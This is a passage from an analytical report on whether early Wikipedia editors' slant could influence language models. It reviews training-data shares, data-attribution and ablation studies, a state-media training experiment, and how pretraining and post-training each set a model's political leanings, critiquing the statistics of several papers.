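The delay does little to increase the influence of editors from 2002, though. A snapshot from March 2023 already reflects over two decades of other people's editing, and two more years would probably not have changed the early editors' share much. The delay matters more for recent disputes, where a slant that editors fixed in 2024 can remain in a model people still use in 2026.

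Developers also remove a lot from the articles before training. The Olmo 3 team used a program called WikiExtractor to strip the formatting, and dropped pages of 25 words or fewer. WikiExtractor normally discards footnotes, tables, and banners warning that an article's neutrality is disputed. NVIDIA removed the References, Notes, See also and External Links sections before using the rewritten articles.

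Extraction strips out footnotes and warning tags, which weakens the argument that Wikipedia's biases do less harm because readers can see the sources and warnings. For example, the sentence "The raid killed 40 civilians" might have a footnote to one side's press office and a tag asking for a better source, but only the sentence is left after extraction. A sentence that names its source in the text, such as "According to the army, the raid killed 40 civilians", keeps its attribution. Extraction therefore does the most damage where editors relied on footnotes to show whose view they were reporting.

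### The early supereditors' share

Suppose the early supereditors wrote 20 percent of the words in the snapshot. Nobody has measured the real figure, and 20 percent is probably too high if it counts only words written in the early years. Even in 2009, text from before 2004 could have made up at most about 5 percent of the Roman Empire articles that Aaltonen and Seiler studied.

In Olmo 3's main stage, 20 percent of 2.51 billion tokens is about 0.5 billion. That is 0.008 percent of the stage's 5.93 trillion tokens, or roughly one token in 12,000. With 5 percent instead of 20, it would be one in 47,000.

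If a fifth of the exercises were based on passages by the same editors, those exercises would add 0.6 billion tokens, or 0.6 percent of the midtraining mixture. This is far more than 0.008 percent, but it counts the editors as the source of exercises that a language model wrote.

Under the same assumption, that early supereditors wrote 20 percent of all the Wikimedia text, their words would make up 1.7 percent of Comma's training mixture, about 200 times their share of Olmo 3's. With shares this different, an argument about language models in general can't be correct for both.

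### Why the subject matters more than the total

Wikipedia's share of all training text can understate its influence on how a model treats a particular dispute, because most of the text has nothing to do with that dispute. For example, Olmo 3 trained on 409 billion tokens of computer code, which is unlikely to weaken the influence of a Wikipedia article about a nineteenth-century politician.

The relevant figure is Wikipedia's share of the text about that subject:

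subject exposure = rW / (rW + O)

W is the number of Wikipedia tokens on the subject, r is the number of passes, and O is the number of tokens on the subject from all other sources. Wikipedia's share can also be larger within one language than in the whole dataset. The German Wikipedia was only 0.03 percent of the text prepared for the first phase of Soofi S, but 0.42 percent of the German text.

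Here are two subjects with invented figures, assuming one pass:

| | A minor politician | Napoleon |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in Wikipedia | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Tokens from everywhere else | 1,000 | 300 million |
| Wikipedia's share | 50% | 0.01% |
| Part of the article that an early editor wrote | 60% | 5% |
| Early editor's share of all text on the subject | 30% | 0.0005% |

The early editor's share of the text about the politician is 60,000 times their share of the text about Napoleon. If other websites took their information about the politician from Wikipedia, the editor's influence would be even greater. Later editors are also less likely to have corrected the obscure article.

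But even if Wikipedia supplies a large share of the text about a subject, a model may not learn much from it when there is very little text overall. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that models answer factual questions more accurately when more of their training documents are relevant to the question. A model trained on a single short article about a politician may not retain it, in which case it can't reproduce the article's slant. With Olmo 3, there is also a good chance that the article wasn't in the main mixture.

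An early editor would therefore have the best chance of influencing a model on subjects that come up often enough for the model to learn about them, but mostly in text derived from Wikipedia. One example would be a medieval battle that dozens of websites describe by paraphrasing the same Wikipedia article. The Allen Institute has published Olmo 3's training data, so a researcher could pick a few hundred such subjects, find every document about them, and count how many repeat wording that WikiWho traces to an early editor.

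## Testing what Wikipedia text changes in a model

Nobody has shown that training on Wikipedia changes a model's opinions, which is what the seventh link in the claim requires. Researchers have found weaker signs of influence. The associations that politicians' names have in Wikipedia partly match those in an OpenAI model, about a hundred Wikipedia passages made text of the same kind more predictable to a small model, and a model trained without Wikipedia wrote slightly more toxic text. The best evidence that coordinated authors can change a model's stated opinions concerns Chinese state media.

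### Similar associations in Wikipedia and an OpenAI model

*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024) collected 1,628 terms, mostly the names of politicians, judges, journalists and news organisations. GPT-3.5 then labelled how positively or negatively each term was portrayed in a sample of Wikipedia paragraphs. Paragraphs about right-leaning American politicians were more negative on average than those about left-leaning ones. The study found no such difference for British MPs or American think tanks.

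To look for the same pattern in an OpenAI model, Rozado used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or passages. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The comparison had four steps:

1. Make embeddings from an October 2022 copy of the English Wikipedia, using an older algorithm called word2vec.
2. Measure how close 878 positive and 878 negative words lie to the left-leaning and right-leaning names. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
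3. Do the same with text-embedding-3-large, an embedding model from OpenAI.
4. Correlate the two sets of results.

Rozado found a "mild-to-moderate" correlation, and in City Journal called it "a slight similarity". Companies use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a separate product from ChatGPT, for tasks such as search, although the report describes OpenAI's embeddings as a component of ChatGPT. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT answers a political question.

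Rozado's study also can't show that the associations in OpenAI's models came from Wikipedia. Rozado reasonably rules out influence in the other direction, since the models are unlikely to have written Wikipedia's 2022 text, but concedes that a hidden variable could have influenced both. News coverage is an obvious candidate, because Wikipedia's editors are supposed to reflect published sources and OpenAI's training text presumably includes many of the same newspapers.

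One could test this by making a third set of embeddings from news articles. If r_WO is the correlation between Wikipedia and OpenAI, r_WN between Wikipedia and the news, and r_ON between OpenAI and the news, then the correlation that remains after allowing for the news is

r = (r_WO − r_WN·r_ON) / √((1 − r_WN²)(1 − r_ON²))

Suppose the three correlations were 0.4, 0.7 and 0.55 (invented figures). The correlation left after controlling for the news would be about 0.03, so the news would explain nearly all of the similarity. Google's published word2vec embeddings of news articles are too old to include many of the politicians. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a much higher correlation of 0.88 between the political stances in whole training datasets and those of models, but Wikipedia is only one of many sources in such datasets, so the other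 sources could explain that similarity too.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published Rozado's report without peer review. Bayer (2024) reviewed the report for Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased? Perhaps* and still considers it worth taking seriously. Bayer's main complaints are that Rozado apparently didn't compare GPT-3.5's labels with human ones, and that eight of the ten groups of people and organisations were American. A left–right gap by American standards may look different in an international encyclopedia. Rozado did check that terms like "prosperity" scored well and "Joseph Goebbels" scored badly, but political sentences are harder to label. GPT-3.5 labelled one paragraph as negative toward a free-market think tank for saying that a trade union had "clashed frequently" with the think tank, which could simply be an accurate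 description of a dispute.

Even a proven effect would mostly come from later editors. Rozado's list includes the members of Congress elected in 2020 and the state governors of 2022. Editors in 2002 couldn't have written most of the paragraphs about them, because many of these people weren't in politics yet.

### Tracing a prediction back to particular edits

Data attribution, a more direct approach, estimates how much individual training documents contribute to a model's predictions. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) applied it to edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a loose coalition of volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia. The group had made 125 edits to 115 articles on subjects such as fast-food chains, supermarkets and politicians. Gnauck belongs to the group, and the paper discloses its authors' ties to animal welfare organisations.

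The basic idea comes from how training works. For each document, the training procedure calculates a gradient, which specifies how the model's loss (its prediction error) depends on each of its internal numbers. It then moves those numbers a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. If g_d is the gradient for a document, g_q is the gradient for a question, and η is the size of the step, then one step of training on the document changes the loss on the question by about

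−η (g_q · g_d)

Suppose a model has two internal numbers, and the question's gradient is (2, 0). A document with a gradient of (3, 1) gives a dot product of 6, so with a step size of 0.01, training on it lowers the loss on the question by about 0.06. A document with a gradient of (0, 4) gives 0, so training on it makes no difference. Gradient similarity is a way to find documents like the first.

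Brazilek and colleagues used a method of this sort, TrackStar, on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each of 36 passages by the group with another section from the same article, such as a company's history. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the group's passages made up an average of 68 percent of the five highest-scoring documents, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For 90 general questions about the same companies and people, the figure was 52 percent.

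One would expect passages about animal welfare to resemble questions about animal welfare more than a list of store locations would. The result also doesn't show that Llama learned anything from the edits, because one can calculate a document's gradient even if the model never trained on it.

The second method, MAGIC, estimates what would have happened if a document had been missing from training. It saves the training state at every step, then works backwards through the saved states, adding up the effects that a small change in the document's weight would have had on the final loss on a question. This includes the document's effect on all later steps, which a single gradient comparison leaves out.

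For this test, Brazilek and colleagues took a smaller finished model, Llama 3.2 1B, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 236 documents. Half were the group's passages and half were random extracts from Wikipedia. They did this five times with the documents in different orders. Each time, the ten most influential documents for the animal welfare questions were all the group's passages, compared with four to six out of ten for the general questions.

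The ten-out-of-ten result is a ranking, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. On average, the group's passages lowered the loss on animal welfare questions by roughly 0.003 more than the random extracts did. If that is loss per token, each passage changed perplexity by about 0.3 percent.

To check MAGIC's estimates, the team left out five subsets of the documents in turn and compared the predicted effects with the actual effects. Both ranked the subsets in the same order in all ten runs. That is reassuring, but the reported significance of p < 10⁻²³ can't be right if each run ranked only five subsets. Five subsets can be ordered in 120 ways, so a run would match perfectly by chance one time in 120.

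The most consistently influential edits contained specific commitments and dates. One described a restaurant group's pledge to stop using eggs from caged hens and a campaign group's complaint that progress was slow. Short summaries of politicians' positions had much less influence. If this holds more widely, editors may affect models more through the facts they choose to include than through the opinions they report.

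### A gain in prediction, but no measured opinion

Finally, Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the group's passages and another on the random extracts. They then measured perplexity, where a lower number means the model predicts the text better:

| Model | Perplexity on animal welfare text | Perplexity on random extracts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
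| Fine-tuned on the group's passages | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the random extracts | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The headline figure of a 32 percent improvement compares 8.4 with 12.4. Compared with the original model, the improvement was 29 percent.

The methods section describes testing both models on the same two sets of text used to train them, although the abstract calls the test text "held-out", which would mean the model had not trained on it. Some of the improvement is therefore probably memorisation. Training on the random extracts produced a similar improvement on those extracts.

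A model can become better at predicting a text without becoming more likely to express its views. For example, a model trained on speeches from both sides of a debate would predict both better. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure what a chatbot would say in a conversation, which is what most people would take "values" in their title to mean.

They also had no animal welfare text by other authors, so the experiment can't separate the effect of covering the subject from the effect of the group's slant. They could have fine-tuned a third model on the egg industry's account of the same pledges. If that model had done just as well on the group's passages, the benefit would have come from the subject. If it had done worse, or had given different answers about caged hens, that would be evidence that the group's choice of facts or wording mattered.

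### Extrapolating to the largest models

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the edits have "already shaped" how the leading commercial models treat animal welfare. They estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker than in their experiments. Part of the argument is a calculation for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1 trillion for their small one. They assume that developers give Wikipedia three times its normal weight and go through it three times, so the dilution is

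15 trillion / (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

The effects measured with MAGIC and perplexity came from fine-tuning on 236 documents, so 1 trillion is the wrong starting point. If each passage averaged 300 tokens (an invented figure), the group's 118 passages would contain about 35,000 tokens, or half of the fine-tuning text. In a 15-trillion-token run that included them nine times, they would make up about one token in 47 million, a share roughly 24 million times smaller.

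Their influence would fall by much less than that, because hardly any of the 15 trillion tokens are about caged hens, and here too the amount of text on the subject matters more than the total. But the experiment can't support a figure of two to five, because we can't work out the real factor from it.

The assumption of nine passes is also doubtful. The Pile gives Wikipedia three times its normal weight by including it three times, so multiplying the weight by the number of passes probably counts the same repetition twice. The formula gives 5 with three passes and 22 with Olmo 3's two-thirds of a pass.

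Brazilek and colleagues also argue that newspapers and campaign groups publish the same facts, which reinforces what a model learns from Wikipedia. These other sources make models more likely to learn about the egg pledges, but they also make the Wikipedia edits less likely to be the reason. Removing the edits would hardly change a model that would have learned the same facts from newspapers.

The animal welfare passages also came after all of Llama's ordinary pretraining. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, which describes a similar experiment on state media, warns that recently added documents influence models more.

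### An experiment that did measure opinions

The state media experiment in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the opinions in a model's answers and compared texts from different sources on the same subjects, neither of which the animal welfare study did.

Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13b, which had been trained on relatively little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three collections of Chinese documents: news articles that the Chinese government had scripted, other articles from state-controlled media matched to the scripted ones by topic and date, or a random sample of web pages. After each model went through ordinary post-training in English, they compared its answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a model without the extra Chinese text.

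After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to the government almost 80 percent of the time. All three collections moved the answers in that direction, but the scripted articles moved them most. The second collection covered the same events, so the amount of text about Chinese politics doesn't fully explain the difference.

When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on 64,000 web pages both answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 unscripted articles answered no and described a hybrid system, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. This change in opinion persisted after post-training.

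The 80 percent figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. As with the animal welfare passages, the new text came late in training, so the same articles spread throughout a pretraining corpus would probably have a weaker effect. Waight and colleagues accept that they can't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training, but they got similar results when they repeated it with Llama 3.1.

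### Training a model without Wikipedia

Adding text to a finished model can exaggerate its effect. Removing it from the corpus and training again from the beginning is a fairer test of what it contributed. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, did this with models of 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They divided the Pile into nine kinds of source and trained one model without each kind. Here are four of the results, all relative to a model trained on everything:

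| Source left out | Share of the text removed | Toxic generation | Answers to questions based on Wikipedia | Average for all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and forums | 1.2% | +0.4 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb (web pages) | 6.9% | −5.2 | −2.0 | −1.4 |

Toxic generation means continuing a prompt with insults, profanity or similar text, as judged by an automated classifier. The score appears to average the percentage changes on three tests. Leaving out Wikipedia increased toxic generation mostly on harmless prompts, where the rate rose from 45.4 to 49.4 percent. On prompts that were already toxic, it rose only from 88.9 to 89.0 percent.

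Wikipedia has about half as much profanity as the average for the Pile, so removing it could plausibly make a model ruder. But the rate on harmless prompts rose by almost 9 percent, which is surprisingly large because removing 2.1 percent of the text raises the share of everything else by only about 2 percent. Perhaps Wikipedia influences a model's tone more than its length suggests. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model without it, though, so random variation between training runs could also explain part of the rise.

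The effect on knowledge was small on average but uneven. Scores fell by 5.3 points on questions based on web pages and by 4.4 points on common-sense questions. They rose by 7.2 points on "contrast sets", which make small changes to a question to test whether the model responds to them. The average over 27 sets of questions fell by 0.3 points.

Removing books from the corpus hurt answers to Wikipedia-based questions more than removing Wikipedia did. Books were a larger part of the corpus, but the result also suggests that other sources contain much of what Wikipedia does. However, before testing, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches whose answers come from Wikipedia articles. Even the model "without Wikipedia" had therefore learned from some Wikipedia material.

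None of the tests measured political views or other opinions. Nearly all of Wikipedia's editors also contribute to its polite tone, so this result isn't evidence that any particular group of them influenced the model.

### Cheaper ways to remove a source

Retraining a large model to test each source is very expensive, so researchers have looked for approximations. In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) made Llama 2 7B "unlearn" parts of its corpus, including Wikipedia. They ran training in reverse on the chosen text, so that the model got worse at predicting it, and retrained the model on other text whenever its general performance slipped. They stopped when the model predicted the chosen text no better than it had originally predicted a scrambled version.

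Unlearning Wikipedia's mathematics articles raised the model's perplexity on them from 5.6 to 28.1. Its perplexity on history articles rose only from 5.4 to 6.1, but on physics articles it almost doubled. Making a model unlearn one slanted article might therefore also damage what it knew about the subject from better sources. Zhao and colleagues tested 31 sets of tasks, mostly on reasoning, knowledge and code, and none on political opinions. They suggest that Wikipedia may be particularly important for connecting languages, since many of its articles cover the same subjects in several languages.

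They also point out a weakness in gradient-based attribution methods, which treat each document's effect as independent of the others. A group of related documents can affect a model even when each has little effect alone. This could apply to hundreds of articles that an early editor framed in the same way. Deleting all of them might change the model even if deleting any one would not.

Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024) offer another shortcut in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*. A corpus with n parts has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so testing every combination of 20 parts would take over a million models. They instead trained one model on each part and averaged the parameters of different models. The averaged model's perplexity predicted well the perplexity of a single model trained on the same parts together. However, all their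 models started from one already trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, so the experiment can't show what a model would be like without Wikipedia.

It is hard to find and remove every sentence that helps a model learn a fact. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers deleted sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a person and their birthplace, before training a model further in a new language. The model still scored 30.1 percent on one test of recall. When they deleted every sentence that mentioned the person at all, the score dropped to 24.4 percent, about the same as the original English model's 24.1 percent. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made almost no difference.

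The model had evidently picked up some facts from the surrounding text. If viewpoints work the same way, deleting an early editor's loaded sentence wouldn't be enough to remove its slant, because later sentences about the same subject could carry the same assumptions. This is a guess, since the experiment covered only facts.

### What a small group of authors would need

Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution will influence models most when it produces a lot of text on a subject, uses consistent wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and used mainly in one country. Chinese state media produce a lot of text with consistent wording. In a large collection of Chinese web pages, 3.1 million documents closely matched state-coordinated articles, about 41 times as many as came from the Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned certain political leaders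 and institutions, up to 24 percent matched.

The early supereditors of the English Wikipedia are a poor fit. They wrote in the language with the most text, had no shared script, and other people have rewritten or added to much of their work. Their most consistent wording probably came from the census bot. The administrators who took control of the Croatian edition are a better fit, since they pushed a shared political line in a smaller language.

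The animal welfare campaign suggests another way to influence models, which is for a few people to write about subjects that others have neglected. Its 125 edits would be a tiny amount of work for a supereditor like Steven Pruitt. If so few edits really can affect a large model, editors don't need to have joined Wikipedia early or rank among its most active contributors to have an influence.

A direct test of the early supereditors' influence would require at least three models, identical except for their Wikipedia text. The first would train on a normal snapshot. The second would train on a copy without the sentences that WikiWho attributes mainly to early supereditors. The third would train on a copy with the same amount of other editors' text removed from the same articles, to control for the loss of information about each subject. All three would then answer questions about the disputes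 those articles cover.

The experiment would need many questions, because the effect is likely to be small. If two models are equally likely to give the more favourable answer, the margin of error for n independent questions is about 1.96·√(0.25/n). With 144 questions, as in the Chinese experiment, that is 8 percentage points, so a shift of 3 points would probably go unnoticed. Getting the margin down to 1 point would take about 9,600 questions. The researcher would also have to repeat the training several times to be sure that the difference wasn't due to chance.

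## Separating pretraining from what is added later

A slant that a model picks up from Wikipedia in pretraining must survive post-training to affect the finished assistant's answers. Two recent studies seem to disagree about how likely that is. Tanise Ceron and three colleagues, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that models' political stances closely resemble those in their pretraining corpora. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that models' preferences between countries mostly appear in post-training. Both could easily be right, but neither study measured Wikipedia's contribution.

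### Corpora and models with similar politics

Ceron and colleagues needed models whose developers had published the training data. They chose Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, partly because the three have no major datasets in common, and compared the data with the models in five steps:

1. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out collections of code and mathematics.
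2. Two language models labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.
3. Another language model judged whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as stronger environmental protection and tighter limits on migration. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the dataset's stance is (S − O)/(S + O).
4. They asked each model about 239 statements from European websites that help people decide how to vote. They used 72 combinations of wording and instructions for each statement and collected 30 answers to each, then turned the answers into a stance on the same eight policies.
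5. They correlated the model's eight stances with the dataset's eight stances.

In the Pile, for example, 1,061 documents supported environmental protection and 313 opposed it, so its stance score was (1,061 − 313)/(1,061 + 313), or 0.54. Its score on restricting migration was −0.07, which is almost even.

| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
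| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, pretraining (the Pile) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3, preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 | 0.93 |

In the pretraining data, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. The ratio was highest, at 6.29 to one, in the example answers used in post-training. The real ratios may be higher, because in a test on news articles the labelling models recognised 75 percent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones.

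The average correlation is 0.88, but each correlation is based on only eight policies. For Falcon 2, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant, partly because so many of its answers were unusable.

A bigger problem is that the pretraining corpora resemble each other even more than they resemble the models, with an average correlation of 0.96. Olmo 3's base model correlates at 0.92 with its own main corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.956 with Falcon 2's. Those two figures alone imply that Olmo 3's base model correlates with Falcon 2's corpus at somewhere between 0.76 and 0.99, although its developers didn't train it on that corpus. The method therefore can't show which collection a model got its politics from, let alone which website within a collection.

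### Country preferences before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent compared seven base models with the post-trained versions released by the same developers. One developer is French, two are American and four are Chinese.

Bladon and Bent's test describes an incident between two countries. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down. The test then asks which country acted more justifiably, and the model must answer A or B. Bladon and Bent ran the scenarios with 28 pairs of countries, swapped the order of the names, and varied which country was the aggressor. They also asked which country acted less justifiably, because a real preference should produce the opposite answer. For their main results, they kept the 31 of 79 scenarios where the answers usually reversed.

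They didn't wait for the model to write an answer. They read the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B" as the next token, and calculated

score = log P(China's letter) − log P(the other country's letter)

A score of 0 means no preference. A score of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and 3 means about 20 to 1. The English results for the Chinese developers' models were:

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
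|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

The three Western models all moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. The Qwen result is by far the most striking. Its base model had no significant preference, and its post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. (Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift in the odds, but moving from −0.15 to +2.91 multiplies them by about 21.)

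Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from the developer's country. If there were no real pattern, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 12.5 percent of the time, so the result isn't statistically significant. A test that also accounts for the size of each shift gives p = 0.032, but it still includes only seven developers. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that anyone intended it. As *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out, a developer's region affects the training data, the choice of languages and the moderation rules, and these are hard to separate.

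### A base model's leanings are hard to measure

Bladon and Bent describe six of the seven base models as near neutral. They leave out GLM 4 because its supposed base model may already have had some post-training. But Mistral's base model put only 0.04 percent of its probability on A or B, so its score means very little. The other five scored between −0.15 and −0.47, so "near neutral" is a fair description, although all five leaned slightly against China.

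All seven base models were more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. Post-training can't explain this, except perhaps for GLM 4. The difference could come from the Chinese text in pretraining, or from the translations, which Bladon and Bent produced with a language model.

A base model may also have a preference that a forced choice doesn't reveal. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared what a model represents internally with how it answers, though not for political questions. It used simple classifiers, called probes, to read information from the model's internal numbers. When probes were applied to the text the model had to judge, those trained on the base model still worked fairly well on the post-trained version, and vice versa. When they were applied at the point where the model was about to answer, they transferred much less well,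 especially in the deeper layers. Post-training had mainly changed how the model turned information into an answer. If that also happens with countries, Qwen's base model could have had associations that its A-or-B answers didn't show.

Bladon and Bent acknowledge this possibility, and their follow-up shows that the result depends heavily on the test. When they let Qwen explain its reasoning before choosing, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices were split almost evenly between China and the other country. GLM 4's score moved further from zero, from −0.10 to −2.47.

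A different test of a larger Qwen model found no preference for China. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave models a neutral description of a historical event along with two national viewpoints. On disputes between the United States and China, Qwen2.5 72B chose the American view 31 percent of the time and the Chinese view 21 percent. Otherwise, it rejected both or called them equally correct. The 10-point gap could easily be chance because there were only 14 such events, but odds of 18 to 1 should have been visible.

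### Changing the stance without changing the base model

The best evidence that post-training can set a model's political stance comes from experiments that keep the base model the same. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of the same Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two popular sets of example answers. The researchers asked the trained models 550 questions on 11 subjects, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

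The copies expressed different views. On immigration, training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, raised a small Llama 3 model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated exercises, raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Much of the WildChat change happened in the first tenth of training.

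Bhatia and colleagues suggest that training on WildChat made the models more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. If so, a model can learn political tendencies from the answers of another company's assistant.

They also found that later training on people's preferences between answers did little to change the stances, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar views. However, one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27.

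Comparisons of existing models suggest the same conclusion. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) put 89 political statements to 11 models in 30 ways. Models trained to follow instructions leaned left, while base models scored close to zero, with a lot of uncertainty. But the scoring makes it hard for a base model to get any other result. The test includes a reversed version of each statement and counts a model that agrees with both versions as unbiased, so a base model that agrees with whatever it reads would score zero regardless of its political lean.

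*Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (2024) avoids forced choices by having models write news articles, which base models can do without following instructions. There too, only the instruction-tuned models showed a significant political shift. The apparent neutrality of base models is therefore less likely to be just a product of forced choices.

### What survives from pretraining

Before these studies, the usual view was that a model inherits its politics from its corpus. The standard source for this view is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023). They gave language models additional pretraining on partisan news and social media, then trained hate speech and misinformation detectors on top of politically biased models. They found that pretrained models had political leanings that reinforced the polarisation in their corpora, and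 that these leanings carried over into the detectors' decisions. However, a detector is very different from a modern assistant, and adding partisan text at the end of pretraining probably exaggerates its influence.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is a closer test of whether a modern assistant keeps what it learned in pretraining. The researchers pretrained models on text that differed in what it said about AI, then gave them all the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The models pretrained on more positive text about AI still behaved better afterwards than the comparison models. Differences from pretraining can therefore survive a realistic amount of post-training, although political views may not persist in the same way as views about AI.

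Commercial assistants also show signs of it. Waight and colleagues, whose experiment with Chinese state media is described in the previous section, asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which was which, and judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50 percent.

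Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to post-train their models to favour the government of Turkmenistan in Turkmen, so local-language text in pretraining is a more plausible explanation, though the pattern across countries is only a correlation.

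Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed preferences through each stage of Olmo 3's training. They asked the model for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly. They called a preference deep if the model kept giving the same answer when they put the question into different everyday situations, and shallow if it didn't.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Prompts with a deep preference | Prompts with a shallow preference |
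|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After example answers | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the preferences that post-training added depended on the question's wording. This suggests that pretraining supplies the more stable ones, though not all of them. Even among the strongest preferences in the model trained on example answers, only 62 percent matched the base model's favourite answer. Preferences about butterflies are also weak evidence about geopolitical ones. Qwen's preference for China kept its direction when Bladon and Bent reworded the question in three ways, so it isn't obviously shallow, even if post-training produced it.

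### Direction and size

Separating the direction of a stance from its size resolves much of the apparent conflict. Correlation ignores the overall size of the stances. Suppose a corpus has stances of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4 on three policies, a base model has 0.06, 0.02 and −0.04, and the post-trained model has 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6. Both models correlate perfectly with the corpus, but someone who measured only the strength of the stances would call the base model neutral and conclude that post-training had created the preferences.

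Olmo 3 behaved somewhat like this. Ceron and colleagues found that its stances on the eight policies had the same direction at every stage but were weaker in the base model. On five of the eight policies, the stance in the example answers was also significantly stronger than in the pretraining corpora, so the answers could have strengthened an existing lean.

This can't fully explain Qwen, whose base model leaned very slightly against China. Perhaps the results differ between the two subjects because much ordinary English text expresses opinions about welfare, migration and the environment, while little of it judges which of two countries was in the right when a plane was shot down. Developers may also pay particular attention to how a model discusses their own country.

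It seems likely that pretraining gives a model associations and some weak leanings, and that post-training strongly affects which of them appear in its answers. This weakens the case that Wikipedia's early editors shape a model's viewpoints, but doesn't refute it. A few hundred thousand example answers chosen by a developer can probably outweigh anything the editors of 2002 contributed on the subjects those answers cover. Post-training is less likely to change how an assistant treats an obscure medieval battle, because few developers will have written example answers about it.

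### How to isolate Wikipedia

Neither study separates out Wikipedia's contribution. Bladon and Bent didn't examine training data, and Ceron and colleagues break their results down by source only for news. Among politically slanted documents from 94 popular American news outlets, between 80 and 86 percent came from outlets they classified as left-leaning. They present this as independent support for their ratios, but 74 of the 94 outlets were in the left-leaning group, so the share would have been 79 percent if every outlet had supplied the same number of documents.

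The sample is also too small to show much about Wikipedia. If Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 documents was close to its 0.04 percent share of the tokens, the sample contained about 200 Wikipedia articles, of which perhaps 12 were political. A researcher could easily fix this by running the same classifiers on all the Wikipedia articles in the corpus. That would show which way the articles lean, but not whether they affected the model.

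To find that out, a researcher would have to vary Wikipedia and post-training separately. One base model would train on Wikipedia's articles and the other on the same amount of text about the same subjects from elsewhere. Both would then go through the same post-training, and the researcher would test all four versions. Here is what the results might look like, with invented scores for how far the answers lean to one side:

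| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| With Wikipedia | 0.10 | 0.60 |
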